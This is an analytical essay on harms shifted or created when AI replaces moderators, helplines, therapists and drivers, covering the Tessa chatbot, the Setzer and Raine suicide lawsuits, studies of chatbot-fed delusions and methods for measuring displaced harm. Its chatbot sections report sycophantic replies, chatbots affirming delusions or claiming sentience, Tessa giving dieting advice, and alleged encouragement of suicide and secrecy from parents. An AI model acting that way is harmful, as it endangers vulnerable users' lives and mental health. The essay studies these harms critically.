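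No platform or AI company publishes the total hours that its moderators, labellers and testers spend on disturbing material. Without those totals, the best guess is that automation has greatly reduced how much disturbing material people must view to moderate a given number of posts. It is much less certain that fewer people are becoming ill, because the number of posts keeps growing and some of the work has moved to places where workers have less protection.

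### Moderators who lose their jobs

A moderator who loses the job to software no longer has to watch the videos, but also loses an income and often the health cover that came with the job. As with displaced drivers, these losses need to be counted separately, and some people will end up better off.

Telus, a contractor for Meta, cut more than 2,000 jobs in Barcelona in April 2025, according to The Star. RMIT reports that 720 people in Dublin, all at one contractor for moderation and AI training, were at risk of losing their jobs in 2026. Labellers' jobs are also vulnerable because companies increasingly want specialists with doctorates instead of people who can do basic classification.

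AI isn't responsible for every dismissal. Foxglove, a British group that supports the Kenyan claimants, says Sama's moderators lost their jobs in 2023 as punishment for complaining about pay and conditions. Since Meta then used moderators in Ghana, those redundancies are better evidence of outsourcing than of automation. RMIT reports that Meta also ended a major contract in February 2026, which left more than 1,000 Kenyan data labellers without work. Odongo is probably describing the same job losses, but calls the workers moderators and dates their dismissal to April.

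Workers who are already ill don't recover just because their exposure ends. The Kenyan claimants still had symptoms at least a year after leaving, and Odongo reports that Sama sent the 2026 group home to look after their mental health on their own. Many had signed confidentiality agreements that kept them from explaining to a therapist what had made them ill. Abrha couldn't find another job in Nairobi and eventually went back to Tigray, although it was still dangerous.

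Automating the job can't undo the harm already done to these workers. But the company could use part of what it saves on wages to keep paying for their treatment after it dismisses them.

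## Deaths, delusions and court cases involving chatbots

Most trials of therapy chatbots exclude suicidal and psychotic people, so the evidence on the worst outcomes comes mainly from individual cases. A case with a full transcript can show that a product is capable of a particular failure and how that failure unfolded. But it can't show how often the failure happens, because conversations that go well rarely reach a court or a newspaper. It also can't show whether the same person would have done better talking to a friend, a therapist or nobody.

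### The eating-disorder helpline

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran a helpline for more than 20 years. Nearly 70,000 people used it in its last full year, according to WAER's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* (2023). Five or six paid staff ran it with two supervisors and a changing group of 90 to 165 volunteers. In late March 2023, the staff notified NEDA that they had formed a union. Four days later, NEDA told them their jobs would end in June and it would move to a chatbot called Tessa.

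NEDA denied that the union played any part in it. Contacts had more than doubled since the pandemic began, and many of the people contacting the helpline were suicidal or suffering abuse, which the volunteers weren't trained to handle. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and a reply could take 6 to 11 days. NEDA also told volunteers that it now had a legal duty to report self-harm and child abuse, which was driving up its insurance premiums.

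*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa as a prevention course designed for women at risk of an eating disorder. Its developers screened out participants who already seemed to have a disorder and told them about other help, including NEDA's helpline. NEDA was therefore replacing the helpline with a program whose developers had relied on the helpline as a backup.

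The developers also read 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and found that Tessa's scripted praise sometimes rewarded harmful thoughts. One user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, and Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" The team rewrote such replies and found only minor errors in the last 26,305 comments. Reading all the comments took little time, at most 60 hours over six months.

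Cass, the company that operated Tessa, later added a feature that let the chatbot generate new answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa and got advice on losing weight and restricting calories. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder, even if many people would find it harmless. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots. NEDA said it had never known about the new feature, while Cass's founder said the contract covered it.

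The helpline closed anyway. Its workers gave June 1 as the closing date in a statement published in Tech Workers Coalition's *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do* (2023), and a University of North Carolina directory, *National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA)*, lists the helpline as discontinued. People who would have used it had to find another service or go without.

Maxwell was testing Tessa, and neither NEDA nor its critics have identified a user who became ill because of the chatbot's advice. The larger harm was probably the loss of the helpline, even though it was slow, and a count of the chatbot's bad answers would not include that harm.

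### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. The account here comes from her complaint, as summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The court had to treat her allegations as true at that stage, and no trial has tested them.

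Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters modelled on the television series *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and quit the basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know about the app and blamed social media. The following February, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked a character what it would say if he could come home to it right now. The reply urged him to come home, and he died soon afterwards.

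If the transcripts are accurate, the app played the lover of a 14-year-old and answered his last message in character. Sewell had told the same character earlier that his life was meaningless and that he would keep living so they could be together again. An attentive person who had read that should have been alarmed, though a stranger might also have missed what "come home" meant.

The case can't establish that he would have lived without the app. He also had a human therapist, who didn't prevent his death. We can learn little from that about how humans and chatbots compare, because the therapist didn't have the most important information, which was stored on the company's servers.

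Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output is speech, which users have a constitutional right to receive, and that the app isn't a product. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. The judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement in principle covered several similar lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, and it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

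### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from the people who loved him. They also alleged that it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued.

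In its court filing that November, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about years of suicidal thoughts that began before he used it, and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT didn't cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). In a public statement, OpenAI (2025) said it had given the transcripts to the court under seal. The family chose to keep only some of them sealed.

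Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still encourage the user in between. The repetition also weakens OpenAI's defence a little, since a person who had made the same suggestion 20 times without success would probably try something else, such as calling the user's parents. But the earlier suicidal thoughts mean that ChatGPT wasn't the original cause of the danger, so the dispute is over whether it made the danger worse.

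*Raine v. OpenAI* was still under way in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia article of that name. In February, a San Francisco judge grouped 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, MLex reported in *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

In October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI within a week, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. That week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in which it represents the plaintiffs, including one concerning the death of a 15-year-old.

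### Delusions in chat logs and hospital records

Psychiatrists have also begun to publish cases of people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. In *You're Not Crazy*, Joe Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s whose episode began with drug use. His chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted his doctors' advice.

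The most detailed evidence comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group, and used an AI model to classify all 391,562 messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. People checked every message the model classified as suicidal or violent, and confirmed that 69 were suicidal. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56% of these, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 10%. When users wrote about harming others, the chatbots discouraged violence only 17% of the time.

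These percentages describe conversations that had already gone badly, because the researchers recruited people who said they had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. A typical user's chatbot may respond very differently. The logs are still strong evidence that chatbots fed some people's delusions, because they show the replies in order.

Hospital records cover more cases in less detail. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a 2026 preprint, searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. Raters judged that 28 patients had experienced "AI psychosis", 17 of them in their first psychotic episode. In 18 of the 28 cases, the AI had mainly amplified an existing problem. Most of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a particularly sycophantic model, in May 2024. That timing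 is only weak evidence that the model was to blame, because ChatGPT's user numbers were also growing quickly and doctors were becoming more likely to ask about it.

A Danish study, described in Aarhus University's *New research*, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. It found 38 whose notes suggested that a chatbot might have harmed their mental health, including 11 with delusions. The notes of 32 patients described apparently constructive uses, such as learning about their illness or relieving loneliness. Neither number shows how common these effects are, because clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots and had more reason to record a problem than a pleasant chat.

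Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the link between heavy chatbot use and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem in the university's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. As with loneliness, the illness may lead to heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. Chat logs that start well before the illness could help by showing whether the strange beliefs or the heavy use came first.

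### Which of these failures are new

People can do most of what these chatbots did. In 2017 a Massachusetts court convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend, largely by text message, to kill himself. Friends and relatives can share a delusion, and cults can spread one. Therapists sometimes abuse their patients. When the psychologist Kenneth Pope pooled eight American surveys of therapists, mostly from the 1980s, 4.4% admitted to sexual involvement with a client. Partners are far more dangerous than therapists. The United Nations estimates that partners or relatives killed about 50,000 women and girls in 2024.

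A chatbot can't commit that violence. Its failures in these cases differ from human ones mainly in three respects.

Chatbots are available at all hours, while a weekly therapist is present for one hour in 168 and a partner has to sleep. Some of the people Moore and colleagues studied exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) points out that late-night use can make people lose sleep, which raises the risk of psychosis in those who are vulnerable. Constant availability also helps someone who is frightened at 3 a.m. and has nobody to call.

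**Agreement with the user's beliefs.** Most friends would eventually object if someone claimed to have invented faster-than-light travel. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest that delusions may grow when a chatbot copies the user's language, personalizes its replies and confirms the user's beliefs without checking them against reality. They present this as a framework for research and haven't tested it. Flattery from a chatbot can also affect all its users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

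Replacing a therapist with a chatbot can remove both the duty and the means to summon help. A therapist who thinks a patient is about to die can phone a relative or an ambulance, and in many places the law requires some protective action. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that Character.AI had no mechanism for alerting an adult. This gap is partly closing. Since September 2025, OpenAI has offered to alert parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's if its systems detect signs of self-harm. An adult who lives alone may still have nobody for the company to alert.

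NEDA gave its duty to report self-harm and abuse as one reason for ending its human-staffed helpline. If an organisation has fewer duties when it uses software, it can save money by switching even when callers lose protection.

### How many users would die anyway

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts its users at 1.2 billion a week. If the share hasn't changed and applies to all of them, that is

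1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.8 million people a week

Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization. If OpenAI's users died at that rate, the number of deaths would be

1,200,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 108,000 a year

or about 2,100 a week. At the American rate of about 14 per 100,000, it would be 168,000 a year. The true figure depends on users' ages and countries, but it is almost certainly in the tens of thousands or more, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone.

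Some of those people would have talked to ChatGPT about suicide. If one in ten did, there would be about 10,800 deaths a year with a disturbing transcript, and the chatbot might have caused none of them. A transcript in which the chatbot encourages suicide is much stronger evidence of a failure than a transcript that merely exists. But even thousands of those wouldn't show whether the chatbot had raised the total number of deaths, as this invented example illustrates:

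| | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Total deaths among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 108,000 |
| More harm than good | 2,000 | 1,000 | 109,000 |
| More good than harm | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The last two rows contain the same 2,000 deaths, and the families could bring the same lawsuits. Prevented deaths produce no lawsuits, because someone who calls a friend after talking to ChatGPT and survives has no case to bring. Many families also never see the chats, so case counts alone don't show how much harm a chatbot caused or prevented. Twelve wrongful-death suits are compatible with a chatbot that saves thousands of lives or one that causes thousands of deaths.

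The same caution applies to human care. About a quarter of people who die by suicide in the United Kingdom had contact with mental health services in the year before, according to the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health. Few people would conclude that the services caused those deaths, because people at high risk are the ones who need them.

OpenAI's estimate for psychosis has the same problem. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* calculated that 560,000 people a week, or 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of those people would have been ill without a chatbot.

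Even if a chatbot saves lives overall, that doesn't excuse its maker if it encourages a suicidal teenager. A surgeon who saves 100 patients is still responsible for operating drunk on the next one. Courts mostly decide whether a company was at fault in a particular death, which is a separate question from whether its product raises the number of deaths.

### From licensed professional to product maker

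When a therapist harms a patient, the patient can sue for malpractice or complain to a licensing board, which can stop the therapist from practising, but a chatbot has no licence to revoke. In the Garcia case, the judge noted that Character.AI isn't a "person" with constitutional rights, so the dispute was about what the companies behind it owed Sewell.

The judge ruled that the app was a product, at least for claims about defects in its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The judge also wasn't prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The ruling allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component, much as someone hurt in a car crash might sue the company that made the brakes. It didn't find either company liable, and because the case settled,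 no appeal court has reviewed it.

Illinois took nearly the opposite approach with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025, which keeps responsibility with the professional. Only licensed people may provide therapy. They can use AI for administrative work, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The state can act before anyone is injured, whereas a product lawsuit usually begins after an injury and requires proof that a defect caused it.

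The Illinois law targets services that provide or advertise therapy. Someone who tells a general chatbot about their despair may not be receiving therapy in the legal sense, even if they have no other therapist. If the law drives specialised therapy chatbots out of the state, some of their users may move to general ones with less clinical supervision, which would be a form of displacement. Others may find a human therapist, as the law's supporters hope.

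Product liability could apply to those general chatbots, and it gives companies a financial reason to change their software, which they can do for every copy. Its weak point is the Florida judge's distinction between defects and ideas. The lack of an age check or an alert to parents is plainly a matter of design. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion is harder to classify, because the agreement is an idea expressed in words but also a result of how the company trained the model.

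## Study designs that can tell removed harm from relocated harm

Suppose a company automates a risky job and reports that injuries among its workers have halved. The harm may be gone, it may have moved to somebody else, or people may have stopped reporting it. Other records should look different in each case.

| | Target group | Neighbouring groups and outcomes | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
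| Removed harm | Falls | No rise | Falls |
| Relocated harm | Falls | Usually a rise | Falls by less, or not at all |
| Hidden harm | Reports fall, independent measures don't | No change | No change |

A neighbouring group or outcome is one the harm would most plausibly move to, such as a contractor that takes over the hardest posts. If harm doesn't rise there but the population total doesn't fall, the harm may have moved somewhere the researchers didn't measure.

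The effect may also be too small to detect in the records. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) reports that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or 1.2 for every 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have two or three deaths over the roughly 200 million miles that Waymo has recently been driving each year. Even if robotaxis prevented all of them, nobody could detect the difference in a national total that can vary by a couple of hundred by chance alone.

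Crash reports can fall without crashes becoming less common. In June 2025, the federal regulator set a minimum level of damage for robotaxi crash reports, which would have lowered reports per mile even if the cars drove as before. The regulator had a good reason for the change, but a company could cause the same drop by making injuries harder to report. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on the reporting rule.

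### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists have a simple measure of how much prevented harm reappears nearby. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, used it to evaluate British anti-burglary schemes. Where burglary fell, the surrounding area was more likely to benefit than to suffer.

Let *A* be the harm in the target group, *B* the harm in the neighbouring group, and *C* the harm in a control group that the change didn't reach. With 0 for before and 1 for after, the weighted displacement quotient is

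(*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

Dividing by *C* adjusts for changes that affected all the groups. If harm in the control group rose by 10%, we would expect a 10% rise in the other two groups. The quotient is the unexpected change in the neighbouring group divided by the unexpected change in the target group.

In an invented example, a platform gives its main moderation office an AI system and sends a contractor the posts that the AI can't decide. Another office keeps working the old way. The table shows days of sick leave for mental illness in a year.

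| | Before | After | Expected after | Unexpected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main office (*A*) | 1,000 | 600 | 1,100 | −500 |
| Contractor (*B*) | 400 | 640 | 440 | +200 |
| Unchanged office (*C*) | 500 | 550 | | |

The quotient is

(640/550 − 400/500) / (600/550 − 1,000/500) = 0.364 / −0.909 = −0.4

So two-fifths of the improvement at the main office reappeared as illness at the contractor, and the AI still saved 300 sick days overall. Other results at the contractor would have led to different conclusions:

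| Contractor's sick days after | Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | +0.2 | The contractor's staff benefited too |
| 440 | 0 | Nothing moved |
| 640 | −0.4 | Some harm moved, but less than the AI prevented |
| 1,040 | −1.2 | More harm appeared at the contractor than the AI prevented |

These readings hold only if harm fell in the target group. If harm rose in both groups, the quotient would also be positive and could be mistaken for evidence of a benefit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Be alert to unexpected benefits* therefore recommends checking the target group first and stopping if it didn't improve.

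The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* advises picking a neighbour that the harm has a logical reason to move to and that isn't much larger than the target. An extra 200 sick days would be easy to notice at a contractor that had 400, but not in a national record of millions. The control group also has to be unaffected by the change. If the AI took some of the worst posts away from the unchanged office too, sick leave would fall there and the study would underestimate how much the AI helped.

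Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, dealt with the size problem by drawing two rings, reaching 1,000 and 2,000 feet, around public housing that Milwaukee and Washington were rebuilding. The benefits consistently spread outwards in Washington, but some of the quotients in Milwaukee indicated displacement.

Cahill warns that the quotient is only descriptive. It has no margin of error, and it fluctuates widely when the change in the target group is close to zero. *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights* (Wheeler, 2020) explains an alternative that Wheeler developed with Jerry Ratcliffe. It adds the changes instead of dividing them, which gives the net number of crimes prevented and a margin of error.

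### Staggered rollouts

Companies rarely launch a product everywhere at once, so places that get it later can serve as controls for places that get it earlier. *The Cost of Convenience* applied this method to the arrival of ride-hailing in American cities. Besides the 3% rise in traffic deaths, it examined several related outcomes. Deaths rose among both pedestrians and people in cars, and people drove more, lost more time in traffic and registered more new cars.

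A similar study of robotaxis could count every crash in a city, including those that a robotaxi causes without touching anyone and those that result from extra traffic. Company reports miss most of these.

The weak point of a study that compares cities is the choice of cities. *Vancouver and Uber* estimated what would have happened if Uber or Lyft had entered Vancouver, comparing it first with Seattle, Toronto and Portland, and then with all the cities that Uber entered in 2013. Both the size and the direction of the estimated effect depended on the comparison cities. The researchers then built a "synthetic Vancouver", a weighted average of cities whose earlier trends matched Vancouver's. Robotaxi researchers will need a similar method, since companies don't choose their cities at random.

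A study of moderation could compare languages or countries. Germany's Network Enforcement Act fines platforms that fail to remove hateful posts. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) found that posts became less hateful after the law. Anti-refugee hate crimes also fell, by 1% for each standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. Platforms don't record hate crimes, so a change in how they count posts couldn't explain that drop.

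A University of Mannheim project, *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*, compared tweets about migration in Germany and Austria before and after the law. Austria is a natural control because it shares the language. But Austrians also read tweets from Germany, so the law probably affected what they saw and wrote.

These studies are about a law rather than a switch from people to AI, and they measure hateful posts and crimes, not wrongful removals. The German government said in 2020 that it didn't have the data to judge whether platforms' decisions were right. Researchers studying an AI rollout with only the hate-speech figures could mistake over-removal for success.

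### Trials with a human arm and an empty arm

A trial of a chatbot should compare it with both a human service and no service. The Kai trial is the best precedent, because without its waiting-list group, Kai would have seemed to outperform an effective treatment for anxiety.

To look for relocated harm, the researchers would also have to measure what happens outside the app. They could record emergency visits and later therapy in all three groups. With permission, they could also ask a close friend or relative of each participant how often the two talk. In a study of AI companions, this would show whether the friend or relative has lost anything, which the user may not know.

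### Independent re-review

Appeals miss mistakes that nobody contests. A better way to measure moderation errors is to pick decisions at random and have trained people outside the company make them again, without knowing whether a person or software made the original decision. The insurance institute's researchers did something similar when they judged 736 robotaxi incidents from the companies' own descriptions.

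Checking removals for errors wouldn't take many people. A random sample of about 10,000 removals is enough to measure an error rate of 2.4%, the rate TikTok reported, to within 0.3 percentage points. One reviewer spending 50 seconds on each would need about 140 hours. Including human moderators' decisions would also provide the human benchmark that moderation lacks.

Missed violations are harder to measure. If one in 1,000 of the posts left up breaks the rules, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten violations. The reviewers would have to sample more heavily from posts that users reported or that software scored as risky, then weight the results to match the whole platform. They would also see some terrible material, so they would need the same protections as people who do the job being studied.

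Wikipedia comes closest to this kind of openness, because anyone can see a moderation decision and undo it. In *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied what happens when software flags an edit as a likely problem. Moderators reverted flagged edits more often, and other people were less likely to undo those decisions. This suggests the flags helped moderators catch more bad edits with fewer mistakes, unless people simply defer to a flag. Having people review the same edits without seeing the flags would settle which explanation is right.

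Wikipedia's developers also publicly discuss the error rates of Automoderator, a program that reverts bad edits. On Wikimedia Phabricator, their project-tracking site, they estimate that it would be wrong about 10% of the time if it reverted every edit with a risk score above 0.65, and about 1% of the time if the threshold were 0.87. The higher threshold leaves more bad edits for people to find. Facebook and TikTok make the same trade-off, but users can't see what thresholds they use.

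### Linking records

Researchers can also match the people exposed to a change with records kept for another purpose. To study layoffs, Sullivan and von Wachter matched Pennsylvania workers' employment histories with death records. The same method would work for moderators and drivers who lose their jobs to AI. Waymo and Swiss Re's study of insurance claims is the nearest equivalent for crashes.

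For chatbots, a company could supply usage histories for users who consent, and a health agency could add records of their hospital visits and deaths before removing the names. The evidence would be much stronger if the company released a new version to a random half of users before the rest.

Even then, a study could reliably detect only large effects on suicide. Suppose a country has 5 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. That is 500 deaths, or 250 in each half of the users. A year-long study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 63 deaths between the halves, so the new version would have to change the suicide rate by about a quarter.

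### Who holds the records

| Role | Neighbouring outcome to watch | Record that would hold it | Who controls the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Crashes that a robotaxi causes without contact | Police reports of all crashes in the city | Police and state transport agencies |
| Driver | Extra traffic | Mileage, including empty trips | Robotaxi companies |
| Moderator | Illness among contractors and data labellers | Sick leave and health insurance claims | Outsourcing companies and insurers |
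| Moderator | Wrongful removals | Logs of decisions and the posts themselves | Platforms |
| Therapist | Emergencies, suicides and delayed treatment | Hospital and death records | Hospitals and health agencies |
| Friend or partner | Less time with other people | Surveys of how people spend their time | National statistics offices |

Usage data and injury data are usually held by different organizations. A hospital knows who arrived after an overdose but not who had been talking to a chatbot, and the chatbot's maker has records of its users' conversations but not of their hospital visits. Even a time-use survey would be little help in studying AI companions unless it included questions about them.

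### Standards for crash data

Driving research has a written standard for comparing AI with people. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *RAVE checklist*, make 15 recommendations for studies of driverless crash rates. Five are about making the comparison valid, five about reporting it openly, and five about interpreting it. The group included people from Waymo, Cruise, the insurance institute, Swiss Re and several universities.

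The main difficulty is making the human and driverless data comparable. A robotaxi may need a tow truck after a light bump that damages a sensor, so counting towed cars may not compare equally severe crashes. Crash rates also depend on where and when people drive. Waymo's *do time of day and day of week matter* found that people who drove where and when its robotaxis do would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall driving population. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes.

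When some bias is unavoidable, the checklist recommends showing how much the result depends on each choice, or making the choice less favourable to driverless cars. It also warns against assuming that a good record in minor crashes will carry over to deadly ones.

The checklist deliberately covers only crash rates. A study could follow all 15 recommendations and still miss a data labeller with PTSD or an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi. To detect relocated harm, the checklist needs another recommendation that researchers name in advance where the harm is likely to go and count it there.

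Comparing the mix of crash types, as Jang did, can be done without the mileage data missing for the other companies. But if a company's crashes of every type doubled, the mix would stay the same.

In an April letter to the federal regulator, IIHS (2026) proposed that companies report their mileage every month for each location. It also asked for one up-to-date record per crash, fewer redactions, and the injury codes that police use. Another proposal is to distinguish remote workers who steer a car from those who only advise it, which would make it easier to see what part these workers play in crashes.

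Monthly mileage would prevent errors like one that probably affects *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The paper estimates that Waymo drove 116 million miles in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026 and allocates them according to each city's share of all Waymo's miles through 2025, which gives Phoenix 40%. But Waymo's later totals imply that Phoenix had only about a quarter of the miles added in those cities in the first half of 2026. The paper therefore probably overstates Phoenix's mileage, which makes the city's crash rate look too low.

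Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). It has little to lose from them, since it already publishes its mileage and has a good record. The requirements would add the most information about companies that publish nothing.

### Where these methods fail

Nearly all of these designs fail for **rare harms**. Wheeler and Ratcliffe's method uses eight counts: the target, its neighbour and a control for each, before and after. If each count is about five, the net fall has to be around 12 to rule out chance. The target and its neighbour had only ten cases between them beforehand, so even preventing all ten wouldn't be enough. Giving each death an enormous weight doesn't help, as Wheeler points out, because it magnifies the chance variation too. Researchers have to wait for more cases or study less serious harms that tend to precede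 the rare one.

Harm spread thinly over many people is also hard to detect, because each person's loss is small. The year-long survey of Character.AI users implied a loss of well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced human contact. A trial would need roughly 39,000 people per group to detect an effect that small. It is also getting harder to find a control group that chatbots haven't affected. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so someone who doesn't use a chatbot probably has friends who do, and may lose some of their company. A study that compares groups who get a product at different times has to start before the product has reached everyone.

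The quotient works for sick days at two offices, but it means nothing if one figure is in sick days and the other in deleted accounts, because those harms have no common unit. Criminologists compare different crimes by weighting them, often by the length of the usual prison sentence, but nobody has an equivalent scale for comparing a traumatised moderator with a wrongly banned user.

Researchers can still report the weight at which the conclusion changes. Suppose the AI system in the sick-leave example prevents 300 sick days but locks users out of their accounts for an extra 900 days. Total harm falls only if a day's lockout is less than a third as bad as a day of mental illness. Most people would probably agree that it is for someone who posts holiday photos, but perhaps not for a family whose whole business runs through the account.
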